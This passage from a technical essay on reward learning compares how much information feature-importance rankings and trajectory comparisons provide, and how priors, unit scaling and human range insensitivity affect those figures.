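With four features, the minimum is (3/4)³ = 27/64, or 42%. *Splitting a convex set through its center* (Cook, 2009) derives this figure by cutting a tetrahedron through its centroid, parallel to one face. The top piece is a smaller tetrahedron with 3/4 of the height, so it has 27/64 of the volume, and the other piece has 37/64.

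In the driving example, such a cut corresponds to a pair in which one drive is 0.3 better on speed and 0.1 worse on each other feature. Choosing between them amounts to deciding whether speed deserves more than a quarter of the weight, and the half-space formula gives the same 27/64. The full simplex, before any comparison has cut it, is therefore a worst case for the guarantee. The vector (3, −1, −2) also cuts through the centroid, since its entries sum to zero, and its share of 45% is just above the three-feature minimum of 4/9.

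The centroid moves as answers come in. After a full ranking with distance on top, its weight for distance is 0.521. With the centroid's weights, a drive that is 0.48 better on distance and 0.52 worse on every other feature would score about the same as its alternative. An answer preferring that drive keeps 44% of the ranked region, within the guaranteed range of 42% to 58%.

The bound applies again after every answer, so we can calculate how many cuts are enough in the worst case. With four features, 13 centroid cuts always leave less than a thousandth of the space, while 10 cuts would be enough if each removed exactly half. For any number of features, 16 centroid cuts are enough.

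A version of the inequality also covers beliefs that are not uniform. If the density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, at least 1/e of the probability lies on each side of a plane through the mean. Meyer, Nazarov and colleagues (2017) credit this version to Lovász and Vempala in *Generalized Grünbaum Inequality*. Uniform densities on convex regions, bell curves and the family of distributions that Sadigh and colleagues use are all log-concave. With noisy answers, though, the probability on the rejected side shrinks instead of vanishing, so the guarantee no longer determines how much an answer removes.

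### How many answers a given precision takes

Shi and Knox build a complete procedure from cuts through a centre, using centres that are easier to compute than the centroid. One is the analytic centre, the point where the product of the distances to the region's boundary planes is largest. The procedure chooses a plane through the centre, then constructs two trajectories whose difference vector is perpendicular to that plane. A designer can round the trajectories' feature totals to make them easier to read, but this moves the plane slightly.

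The number of answers needed grows in proportion to

n log κ, where κ = nR/ε.

Here R is the radius of the box that initially contains the weights, and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. With four features, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is 400 and n log₂ κ is about 35. Making the tolerance ten times smaller adds about 13. The factor n appears because shrinking a region to a tenth of its width in all n directions divides its volume by 10ⁿ, and each answer provides only about one bit. The formula omits a constant factor, so these figures only indicate how the number of comparisons grows.

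Shi and Knox offer theory without experiments. A single wrong answer could exclude the true weights. The bound is also based on volume, and a region with very little volume can still be long and thin, like the one left by a full ranking. Reaching the bound therefore does not ensure that every remaining weight vector is within ε of the true one.

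## How many trajectory comparisons is a ranking worth?

A full ranking of n features is worth at least log₂(n!) trajectory comparisons, because it gives log₂(n!) bits and an error-free comparison gives at most one bit on average. Rounded up, that is 5 comparisons for four features, 13 for seven and 22 for ten.

These figures are minimums because they assume that each comparison exactly halves the remaining region and that nobody picks the wrong trajectory. They also assume a reward with only a few weights. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) note in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* that methods with a neural network as the reward typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. Nobody could rank the weights of such a network, so there would be no ranking to convert into a number of comparisons.

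### The number of judgements is the same

A ranking doesn't save judgements if the person builds it by comparing two features at a time. Suppose she first says that distance outweighs speed and that lane keeping outweighs smoothness. She then puts distance above lane keeping. Three orders remain, because speed can still come second, third or last. She next says that lane keeping outweighs speed, and finally that smoothness also outweighs speed. Her five judgements have reduced the 24 possible orders of the four features to 12, 6, 3, 2 and then 1.

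Merge insertion, a sorting method that begins this way, needs at most 13 judgements to rank seven items and 22 to rank ten. Each ranking is worth the same number of perfect halvings.

A ranking can take less effort per judgement than trajectory comparisons do. A person can decide that distance outweighs speed by thinking about only those two features, but to choose between two drives she has to watch both and weigh every feature on which they differ. Thirteen comparisons require watching 26 clips, so a ranking of seven features is worthwhile if she can produce it in less time than that takes.

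Some evidence suggests that teaching a robot in words can be quicker than teaching it by comparing clips. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) had ten people teach a robot arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Each person gave 20 answers by choosing the better of two trajectories and 20 by watching a single trajectory and typing how it should change, for example that the arm should move faster. Half the group started with each method.

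Typed answers took 11.3% less time per question than comparisons on average, although the times varied more. Hirota and colleagues attribute the longer comparison times to the second trajectory people had to watch and the time they spent on nearly equal pairs. Nine of the ten participants called the language method time-efficient, and only one said so of comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient, while six found the language method convenient.

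Language also led to better results from the same number of answers. Participants rated the robot's learned trajectories significantly higher over the session (p < 0.05), and their scores in the final survey were 23.9% higher on average. One reason is that a typed request carries more information than a choice between two trajectories. The method assumes that the requested change would improve the trajectory, and would improve it more than other changes the person could have requested.

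A user who makes such a request is not saying which feature matters most. In the study's simulations, the chance that a user mentioned a feature depended on its weight multiplied by how far the trajectory fell short of the ideal on that feature. A person may therefore mention a minor feature because the robot is handling it badly. Hirota and colleagues also had to collect 321 trajectories and 496 sentences beforehand so that a model could learn which words went with which movements. They did not time a ranking of features, so the saving from a ranking is still unmeasured.

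### Comparisons fixed in advance

Halving the region with every comparison requires choosing each pair after seeing the previous answers. Pairs fixed in advance narrow the region less, because many of the later cuts miss the part that remains after the earlier answers.

The triangle for three features shows how much less. One line divides it into two regions, and a second line that crosses the first makes four. A third line can cross the other two at no more than two points. These points divide it into three pieces, and each piece splits one region, so the total rises to seven and not to eight. In general, k comparisons of trajectories with n features divide the simplex into at most

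C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, n − 1)

regions. For four features and ten comparisons, this is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176. Ten two-way answers have 1,024 possible patterns, but no more than 176 of them fit any set of weights. The comparisons therefore give at most log₂ 176 = 7.46 bits on average. Twenty comparisons make at most 1,351 regions and give at most 10.4 bits, so the second ten raise the limit by less than 3 bits.

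Random cuts do not reach these limits, because the regions would all have to be the same size. With two features, ten cuts divide the line segment into 11 pieces, for a limit of 3.46 bits. If the cuts fall at uniformly random points, the average is 2.91 bits. Ten cuts that each halved the remaining segment would give 10 bits.

Random pairs of trajectories may also fail to differ in the features that matter most. One of the test environments in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* was a grid in which touching lava was by far the worst outcome. Two random trajectories seldom differed in how much lava they touched, so many comparisons were uninformative. In that environment, rewards learned from random comparisons did worse than rewards learned from emergency stops, where a person halts the agent partway.

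The table shows how many comparisons it takes to match a full ranking. The figures in the third and fourth columns are minimums.

| Features | Bits in a full ranking | Comparisons chosen one at a time | Comparisons fixed in advance | Fixed list of "which of these two features matters more?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.58 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 12.30 | 13 | 14 | 21 |
| 10 | 21.79 | 22 | 25 | 45 |

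The values in the last column are higher because a fixed list of two-feature questions has to include every pair. Any two features may turn out to be neighbours in the ranking, and only a direct comparison can determine their order. A designer who wants the ranking should therefore ask for the ranking itself, or choose each question based on the answers so far, instead of asking about all 45 pairs.

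### Where a ranking stops

Once a person has ranked all n features, further questions about their order don't narrow the set of possible reward functions. Error-free statements about which weights are larger can never reduce the space to less than 1/n! of its original size. Trajectory comparisons have no such limit, because a new pair of trajectories can test any trade-off between features, however fine.

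Suppose a designer wants to narrow the weights tenfold in every direction. The simplex for four features has three dimensions, so this leaves a thousandth of the volume and takes 3 × log₂ 10 = 9.97 bits. The ranking provides 4.58 bits, and the remaining 5.39 require at least six comparisons. For ten features, the target is 29.9 bits. The ranking provides 21.79, and the rest require at least nine comparisons.

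For ten features, the ranking seems to do most of the narrowing, partly because narrowing is measured by volume. The ranked region is long and thin. Of the nine steps between its corners, the three shortest are already less than a tenth of the longest distance in the full simplex, while the longest is still half of that distance. Some of the 21.79 bits therefore narrow directions that were already narrow enough, and nine further comparisons would probably be too few.

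### Comparisons that a ranking already answers

The bits from a ranking and from comparisons do not simply add up, because a ranking can settle a comparison before anyone asks it. A short test shows when this happens. Number the features by rank, so that d₁ is the difference between the two trajectories on the most important feature, d₂ the difference on the next, and so on. Then add up the differences from the top:

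d₁, d₁ + d₂, d₁ + d₂ + d₃, …

If none of these partial sums is negative, everyone with this ranking prefers the first trajectory or is indifferent. If none is positive, the same holds for the second trajectory. If some are positive and some negative, the ranking doesn't determine which trajectory someone prefers.

The test follows from building the weights in layers, as in the determinant proof. The layer that the top k features share has size uₖ and gives each of them uₖ/k. The difference in reward is therefore

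u₁ × d₁ + u₂ × (d₁ + d₂)/2 + … + uₙ × (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n.

This is a weighted average of the running averages of the differences. The layers can have any non-negative sizes that sum to 1, so the result can take either sign only if some running averages are positive and others are negative.

For example, someone might rank the features, from most to least important, as distance, lane keeping, smoothness and speed. In that order, drive B's advantages over drive A are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, and the partial sums are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. All the partial sums are positive, so anyone with this ranking prefers B, and asking her to compare the two drives would add no information.

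The same expression gives the share of the ranked region that an open comparison keeps. Under the uniform prior, the layers u are uniform on the simplex, so the formula for a trajectory comparison applies inside the ranked region with the running averages in place of the differences. For "distance matters at least twice as much as lane keeping", the differences are (1, −2, 0, 0) and the running averages are 1, −1/2, −1/3 and −1/4. The comparison keeps 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 40% of the ranked region, which matches the result from the chain formula for minimum ratios.

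| Differences, in ranked order | Share kept before the ranking | Share kept after it | Average bits before | Average bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1, −1, −1) | 42% | 100% | 0.98 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, −0.3), drive B over A | 72% | 100% | 0.86 | 0 |
| (1, −2, 0, 0) | 33% | 40% | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| (1, −1, −1, −1) | 12.5% | 50% | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| (0.2, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4) | 3.7% | 14.8% | 0.23 | 0.61 |

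The question in the first row was almost the most informative one possible before the ranking, but it provides no information afterward. The question in the fourth row became more informative. It is equivalent to asking whether distance should get at least half of the total weight, which is unlikely for a feature picked at random but as likely as not for the feature the person ranked first.

Comparisons that a ranking settles are common. Suppose that the differences on the features are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero. A classical theorem about random walks, due to Sparre Andersen, then gives the probability that all the partial sums have the same sign as

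2 × C(2n, n)/4ⁿ.

With four features, a ranking is enough to decide 55% of random comparisons. Without a ranking, the answer is obvious only when one trajectory is better on every feature, which is true of 12.5% of pairs. With ten features, the figures are 35% and 0.2%.

### Rank first, then compare

If a person will give both kinds of answer, the ranking should come first. Suppose she compares the trajectories in the table's first row before ranking the features, and her answer leaves 42% of the space. The comparison gives 1.25 bits and the ranking then adds 3.34, for a total of 4.58 bits, which the ranking alone would have given. If she ranks the features first, the partial-sum test shows that this comparison is unnecessary, and she can instead make one that measures how large the gaps between the weights are.

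The partial-sum test is a special case of the rule Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use to give a score of zero to pairs that are already settled. When a ranking is the only information so far, the lowest and highest possible differences in reward are the lowest and highest running averages. Once other answers have cut the ranked region, its corners change, and a program has to calculate both extremes for each pair.

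An experiment with robot arms supports collecting information about features before asking for comparisons, though it did not use rankings. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a person's demonstrations, which usually show some features well and neglect others. A robot that carries a cup of coffee may have learned to avoid the laptop but not how far to stay from the person. The method sorts the features into three groups. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, discards what they suggested about the poorly taught ones, and assumes weights near zero for the irrelevant ones. It then chooses comparisons by information gain, which favours pairs that differ on the poorly taught features.

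Merker and colleagues ran simulations with four relevant and four irrelevant features. With sorted features, the trajectories that the learned weights rated highest had a true reward 13.0% higher after five comparisons, and 11.3% higher after ten, than with the standard method, which used the demonstrations unaltered. In a study with 12 people, sorted features also led to significantly better rewards after ten comparisons (p < 0.001).

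This does not show how much a ranking would help. A version that only marked the irrelevant features improved less, so much of the gain probably came from discarding misleading demonstrations rather than from narrowing the set of possible reward functions. In the user study, the researchers also supplied the correct grouping, which a robot would have to infer.

The study also tested whether it helps to name the poorly taught feature and ask people to focus on it. With this prompt, participants found the questions easier and reported less workload, and the learned rewards improved. But in simulations with a single poorly taught feature, the benefit peaked after a few comparisons and then declined, because people who focus on one feature reveal nothing about how it trades off against the others. One participant was unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature. After a ranking, the comparisons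 are needed to learn how much to prioritize each feature, so asking people to look at only one would defeat the purpose.

### Asking for the reason behind a preference

A designer can ask about features during each comparison instead of collecting the two kinds of answer separately. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people which of two drives they preferred and then which feature was most responsible for the preference.

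The second answer depends on both the drives and the weights. In the paper's model, people name the feature with the largest product of weight and difference, with some noise. Suppose someone has weights of 0.35 for speed, 0.45 for lane keeping, and 0.1 each for distance and smoothness. Drives A and B differ by 0.3 on speed and 0.1 on lane keeping, so speed contributes 0.105 and lane keeping 0.045. She prefers drive A and names speed, although lane keeping matters more to her overall. A program that treated her answer as the top of a global ranking would exclude her true weights. The two questions are equivalent only when the drives differ by the same amount on every feature.

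Asking for the reason still adds a lot of information. If people answer without error, asking whether they prefer drive A or B gives 0.86 bits on average, and also asking which feature was most responsible raises this to 2.03 bits. The two answers share some information. For example, anyone who names distance must prefer drive B, because A is better only on speed, and B's advantage on distance is then at least as large as A's advantage on speed.

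Basu and colleagues tested the method on a driving reward with seven features, using simulated users who had 20 different sets of true weights and answered up to 40 queries. With both perfect and realistically noisy answers, asking for the reason gave the true weights a higher probability and reduced regret, the reward lost by acting on the learned weights. Ten people then answered 20 queries of each type and compared the drives produced by the two learned rewards in ten new traffic situations. They preferred the drive learned from the queries that asked for a reason 74% of the time.

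That comparison counts queries, and each of the richer queries contains two questions. The 74% therefore shows that the second question helps, but not that it helps more than the extra comparisons people could have made in the same time.

The extra question may also have made the comparisons more reliable. In a pilot study, the researchers estimated a number that measures how consistently people pick the better drive. It was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 when people also gave a reason. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, that increase raises the share of correct choices from 69% to 94%. Basu and colleagues suggest this may be because the program selected pairs that differed on very few features when people were also asked for a reason.

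Letting people answer "I don't know" to the question about features also helped. For one set of true weights, it raised the final probability of those weights from 0.012 to 0.016. But when the program also tried to predict when people would skip the question, the probability fell to 0.003, which surprised the researchers.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, draw a stronger conclusion from the reasons people give. If someone explains a choice by naming certain features, they assume that the other features did not matter to that choice. They then create extra comparisons by swapping the values of the unnamed features between the two options and keeping the same preference.

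In the driving example, suppose a person prefers drive B and mentions only distance. Her preference must then survive any swap of speed, lane keeping and smoothness. This means that B's advantage on distance outweighs the other three differences even when they all count against it:

3w₃ ≥ 3w₁ + w₂ + w₄.

The preference alone leaves 72% of the space, while the preference with this reason leaves 28%, which amounts to 1.83 bits of information. The gain depends on the assumption that people mention everything that matters. If a person names distance because it came to mind first, her reason would rule out weights she might actually have.

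Peng and colleagues also asked a separate question about each feature, such as which of two mushrooms had the better colour. The answers show which values of a feature a person likes, but not how much the feature matters. On the weight simplex, more of each feature is already assumed to be better, so the answers would add no information.

In simulations with six mushroom features, the combined method needed fewer examples than comparisons alone to learn accurate rewards, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where a language model extracted the relevant features from descriptions written by real people.

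The researchers then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, and recorded how long they took to answer 30 queries. Participants who answered a question about every feature took significantly longer than those who only made comparisons (p = 0.03). Those who also described which features mattered did not take significantly longer (p = 0.41), but groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Participants worked from reward functions the researchers had given them, so the times do not include working out what one wants.

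In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people label each preference between two clips with a reason. The paper notes that comparing whole clips constrains only their order and does not uniquely identify the reward for each step.

### Types of feedback compared by volume

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* directly measures how much of the space of possible rewards remains after different types of feedback. It tests demonstrations, comparisons, corrections (where a person improves on the agent's trajectory) and emergency stops in a small grid world with two features. For each type, the researchers drew between 1 and 20 random answers and averaged the remaining share of the disk of possible rewards over 100 repetitions.

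Demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget, and even one reduced the disk to a narrow wedge. This is because a demonstration implies that the person's action at each point was at least as good as every alternative, which gives many inequalities at once, while a comparison gives only one. But the region comparisons left kept shrinking, and from about 15 answers it was nearly as small as the one demonstrations left. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off at much larger regions because their later answers mostly repeated cuts in similar directions.

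With unlimited answers, comparisons leave the smallest region. A demonstration implies that the best trajectory is at least as good as any other from the same starting point, and a complete set of comparisons includes all of these statements. It also includes the order of any two poor trajectories, which demonstrations do not compare. The region for comparisons therefore lies inside the region for demonstrations, and it is strictly smaller if at least one of the extra statements does not follow from the demonstrations. The same argument works for corrections and emergency stops.

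Like a demonstration, a full ranking of n features supplies many inequalities in one answer (n − 1 of them) and is most useful when the budget is small. The experiment did not include rankings, and with only two features a ranking would at most have halved the disk. The experiment also used error-free answers, and it chose pairs at random. Well-chosen comparisons might have caught up with demonstrations sooner.

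## How far do the figures depend on units, signs and starting assumptions?

The shares so far assume a uniform prior, features that run from 0 to 1, and a designer who knows that more of each feature is better. The share kept by a full ranking depends least on these assumptions. It is exactly 1/n! under any continuous prior that stays the same when any two features swap places, by the symmetry proof. The shares for partial orders hold under the same condition, because they come from counting orders. If such a prior is not uniform, these are shares of the probability, not the volume.

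Bounds, ratios and most trajectory comparisons are less robust, because their shares depend on how even the weights tend to be.

### Priors that treat the features alike

The symmetric Dirichlet distributions are a family of priors with one parameter, which controls how even the weights are. A parameter of 1 gives the uniform prior. A parameter of 5 is like giving each feature five light bulbs that burn one after another, and setting its weight to its share of the total burning time. Long and short lifetimes partly cancel out over five bulbs, so very unequal weights become rare.

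The statement "distance matters at least twice as much as speed" keeps 1/3 of the prior probability under the uniform prior, and 14.5% with a parameter of 5. The second figure is the probability, with that parameter, that distance has more than two thirds of the two features' combined weight. It equals the probability of at most four heads in nine tosses of a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time, which is 2,851/19,683. The same method gives the bounds in the table.

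| Answer (four features) | Parameter 1 (uniform) | Parameter 2 | Parameter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Distance matters at least twice as much as speed | 33.3% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Distance deserves at least half of the total | 12.5% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| Distance deserves at least a tenth of the total | 72.9% | 85.0% | 96.5% |
| Drive B is better than drive A | 71.9% | 76.3% | 85.1% |

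The prior can change which answer gives more information. Under the uniform prior, the answer "distance deserves at least half the total weight" gives 3 bits, less than the 4.58 bits from a full ranking. Under a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameter 5, the same answer gives 6.7 bits, while a full ranking still gives 4.58.

The figures also depend on which uniform distribution is assumed for the weights. If the weights are uniform on the non-negative part of a sphere, requiring one weight to be at least twice another keeps 29.5% of the possible weights, because it leaves 26.6 of the 90 degrees between the two axes. If each weight is instead uniform between 0 and 1, with no fixed total, the same requirement keeps 25%.

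### Why tests of rank-based weights disagree

The choice of prior also explains why studies disagree about the centroid weights. A typical simulation draws "true" weights at random, keeps only their order, and uses a formula to turn that order back into weights. The formula succeeds if its weights and the true ones select the same best alternative. *A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis* (Kunsch and Ishizaka, 2019) showed that which formula performs best depends entirely on how the researchers define the space of true weights. Centroid weights perform best only when the simulated people divide a fixed number of points among the features.

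*Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models* (2002) found that centroid weights are a poorer substitute when people rate each feature freely and an analyst then divides the ratings by their sum. *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2016) measured the difference. With 12 features and 12 alternatives, centroid weights scored 83.4% when the simulated people divided a fixed total, but 73.4% when they rated freely. The sum-reciprocal formula, a compromise that gives the feature ranked i-th of n a weight proportional to 1/i + (n + 1 − i)/n, scored 80.2% with a fixed total and 81.7% with free ratings. Centroid weights have an advantage in the fixed-total simulation because they are the average of the true weights it generates for each ranking.

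In *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Criteria Rank-Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2016), centroid weights performed best on average when the true weights were exponentially distributed, and rank-sum weights did when they were uniformly distributed. The first result arises because independent, identically distributed exponential values divided by their total are uniform on the simplex. The distribution of the alternatives' scores seems to matter much less. *Stability of Surrogate MCDA Weights Under Different Assumptions on Value Distributions* found very similar results across several distributions, with a few exceptions.

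Weights from real people can show which prior is more realistic. In *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, sum-reciprocal weights were closest to a large sample of such weights. A formula in which each weight is 0.716 times the one above did equally well on three of the four measures. For four features, both are more even than the centroid weights:

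| Place | Centroid (average under the uniform prior) | Sum-reciprocal | Constant ratio of 0.716 | Average under parameter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

A parameter of 5 is therefore not an extreme assumption, and a realistic value may lie between 1 and 5. But the weights people state may be more even than their actual preferences. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* lists the tendency to give different attributes the same weight as one of the main biases in such judgements. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) also describes an earlier experiment with known correct weights, in which two common methods gave too much weight to the less important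 attributes and too little to the more important ones.

### Priors that already expect an order

A designer seldom thinks that every order of importance is equally likely. If she expects distance to matter more than speed, she might give speed only a 1/16 chance of outweighing distance. Learning that distance outweighs speed would then provide only 0.09 bits of information, while learning the opposite would provide 4 bits.

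The information in a full ranking also depends on the designer's prior. If the designer gives one order of the four features a probability of 80% and divides the rest equally among the other 23, hearing the expected order gives 0.32 bits. Any other order gives 6.85 bits, and the average is 1.63 bits. The usual figure of 4.58 bits is the highest possible average, reached only when all 24 orders are equally likely. A ranking that confirms what the designer expected may still be correct and useful, but it removes little uncertainty.

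A prior can also come from a person's earlier answers. Arcidiacono and colleagues find a reference set of weights that fits her stated preferences, then give each sampled weight vector a probability that falls with its distance from the reference. This distribution is a reasonable starting point for measuring how much her next answer narrows the possible weights, but using it to measure the effect of the earlier answers would count them twice.

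### Unknown signs

If the designer does not know whether a person prefers higher or lower speed, the weight on speed could be positive or negative. The surface of a sphere is then a more natural space for the weights than the simplex, because it includes every combination of signs.

"More important" now has to refer to the absolute size of a weight. With a weight of −0.6 on speed and 0.3 on distance, speed matters more, although its weight is the lower number. There are n! orders by absolute size and 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Swapping features and reversing signs turns any of the resulting regions into any other, so all of them have the same area. Giving the order and every sign therefore keeps

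1/(2ⁿ × n!)

of the sphere. For four features, this is 1/(16 × 24) = 1/384, or 8.58 bits, of which the signs provide 4 and the ranking 4.58. With three features, the signs are worth more than the ranking, at 3 bits against 2.58. If only k of the signs are unknown, the share is 1/(2ᵏ × n!).

This formula also holds for any other continuous prior that stays the same when two features are swapped or when a weight of unknown sign is negated. But a designer who is already fairly sure that people prefer more clearance learns less than one bit from having it confirmed.

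The first trajectory comparison is more informative when the signs of the weights are unknown. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses every preference, so any comparison of two trajectories with different feature totals keeps exactly half of the sphere. Even a preference for a trajectory with more of every feature gives one bit instead of none, because the person might have disliked some of those features.

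### Changing the units

A feature's weight depends on the size of its unit. Suppose the designer measures distance in metres, and a person's weights are 0.6 for distance and 0.4 for speed. A decimetre is a tenth of a metre, so changing to decimetres reduces the weight of distance to 0.06. Speed now has the larger weight, although the person's preferences have not changed.

Measured on the original simplex, "distance has a larger weight than speed" therefore becomes a ratio statement:

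| Unit of distance | Meaning in the original unit | Share kept | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Distance matters more than speed | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| Ten times smaller | Distance matters more than ten times as much as speed | 1/11 | 3.46 |
| Ten times larger | Distance matters more than a tenth as much as speed | 10/11 | 0.14 |

How much a full ranking with distance on top narrows the set also depends on the unit of distance. By the chain formula for minimum ratios, the ranking keeps 1/(1 × 11 × 12 × 13) = 1/1,716 of the original simplex (10.7 bits) if the unit is ten times smaller, and 1/(1 × 1.1 × 2.1 × 3.1), or about 1/7 (2.8 bits), if the unit is ten times larger.

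A designer who assumed a uniform prior in the new units would get 1/2 and 1/24 again. But a prior that is uniform in one set of units is not uniform in another, because rescaling the converted weights to sum to 1 stretches some parts of the simplex and compresses others. If distance and speed are the only features, equal weights in metres become 1/11 for distance and 10/11 for speed in decimetres. The half of the line segment where distance has the larger weight in metres then stretches to fill 10/11 of the segment in decimetres.

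A trajectory comparison, such as a preference for drive B over drive A, means the same thing in any units because the drives themselves do not change. But the share of the simplex it keeps depends on the units. Measuring distance in a unit ten times smaller raises B's advantage on distance from 0.3 to 3, and the preference then keeps 95% of the new simplex instead of 72%. Volume therefore measures information only relative to a chosen scaling, so a number of bits is incomplete unless the scaling is stated.

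### Range or standard deviation

Two common ways to scale a feature are to divide it by its range or by its standard deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies between trajectories. The driving example uses the range. With the standard deviation, a weight is instead the value of a typical difference in the feature. Range-based weights can be converted to standard-deviation weights by multiplying each one by its feature's standard deviation divided by that feature's range, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1.

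Scaling features by their range and scaling them by their standard deviation can give different rankings. Suppose distance from other cars is similar in most drives, so its standard deviation is 10% of its range, while the standard deviation of speed is 30% of its range. Distance then has the larger weight per standard deviation only if its weight per range is more than three times that of speed. If the statement "distance matters more than speed" and the simplex both use weights per range, the statement keeps half of the simplex. If the statement refers to weights per standard deviation instead, it keeps a quarter of that simplex.

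The range is easier to explain because people can picture its two ends, but a single extreme drive can double it. The standard deviation is usually less sensitive to one drive and is a better guide to which features will distinguish typical trajectories. It still depends on the sample, so adding many motorway drives could change the ranking even if nobody's preferences had changed.

The designer also has to decide which range to use. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, distinguishes between local and global scales. A local scale runs from the worst available option to the best, while a global scale runs between extremes that the person sets from experience or imagination. For three televisions priced from $5,050 to $5,200, the local range is $150. If the buyer considers $4,000 excellent and $6,000 unacceptable, the global range is $2,000.

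### What people mean by "important"

Decision analysts try to settle the scale by asking about swings. Instead of asking whether distance is more important than speed, they ask whether going from the worst distance to the best would be a larger improvement than going from the worst speed to the best. The answer should change when the ranges change. If a feature has weight w and its swing becomes T times as valuable, its new weight should be

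Tw/(Tw + 1 − w).

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, tested whether people make this adjustment. Twenty students with usable answers weighted six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a gas plant, with instructions to take the ranges into account. They repeated both tasks after the range of one attribute had changed. Only 19 of the 40 new weights moved in the right direction, and only one was correct. The required changes were usually small, so random variation between the two attempts may have hidden some adjustment.

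A second experiment used a much larger change and a simpler task. Students saw three cars that differed only in fuel economy and weight. The experimenter's importance weights were 0.667 for fuel economy and 0.333 for weight. The fuel economy of every car then doubled, which also doubled the range of fuel economy across the cars, so the new importance weights should have been 0.8 and 0.2. Of 34 students, 24 said that nothing should change, and five gave the correct answer. Another group received instructions that required a change, but only seven moved the weights in the right direction. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that the wording had confused them.

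Later experiments found that how much people adjust for an attribute's range depends on the type of question. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) found that weights from direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Weights from swing questions and from trade-off questions, in which people balance a change in one attribute against a change in another, did change, but by too little. Monat reports these results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the correct adjustment. Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing questions 0.62, and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. People also adjusted too little in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, where the average was 0.34.

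People may neglect the stated range because they already have another one in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people imagine a plausible set of options when they judge importance, which would explain why they can rank attributes before seeing any options. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron that fit this explanation. The range had no effect in five of them and a substantial effect in the sixth, which used arbitrary scales that participants could not relate to anything they knew.

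Rescaling attributes can reverse a sincere ranking of their importance. In an example by Monat, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst rescales each attribute to 0–10 without changing the weights, the cheapest car wins, although it is the worst on everything else. With correctly adjusted weights, price drops from the highest weight to the lowest, at 0.179, and the most expensive car wins easily. With the partial adjustment typical of swing questions, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

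Monat chose these numbers to show the problem, and neglecting the range often does less harm. In the first experiment by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, the students' new weights gave a different best option than the correct weights did in only 3 of 40 cases. But a ranking can be wrong even when it
leads to the correct choice among a few options. A designer who used the car buyer's original ranking to narrow the range-based weights would exclude the buyer's true weights.

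Monat's remedy is to keep the weights people give naturally and use global scales. This works if the ends of the scale match the range people have in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt also considered defining the ranges to cover a plausible set of options, and they suggested dropping the word "importance" and asking people how much they would like to move from the worst level to the best.

For the driving reward, a designer could ask whether increasing the distance to other cars from 2 metres to 20 would be a bigger improvement than increasing the average speed from 30 km/h to 50. Such questions make the ranges explicit, but their wording can still affect the weights. In an experiment with 336 people choosing an apartment, Sun and colleagues found that trade-off weights depended significantly on which attribute was used as the reference for the others. Using both the most and the least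 important attributes as references reduced the bias.

If the question doesn't state the range over which each feature varies, the designer may greatly overestimate how many bits the answer provides. Suppose a person imagines distances that vary by 20 metres, while those in the simulated drives vary by only 2, and that the value of distance rises evenly with each metre. If she and the designer agree on the range for speed, her answer that distance matters more than speed implies only that the designer's weight for distance is more than a tenth of the weight for speed. This keeps 10/11 of the simplex, so the answer provides about 0.14 bits rather than the one bit the designer may count.

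## What happens when people rank or compare wrongly?

If a program treats every answer as a hard constraint, one mistake permanently excludes the true weights. Suppose a person's weights are 0.4 for distance, 0.3 for lane keeping, 0.2 for smoothness and 0.1 for speed, but she mistakenly ranks smoothness above lane keeping. Her true weights then fall outside the region that ranking allows, and later answers can't restore them because answers only remove candidates.

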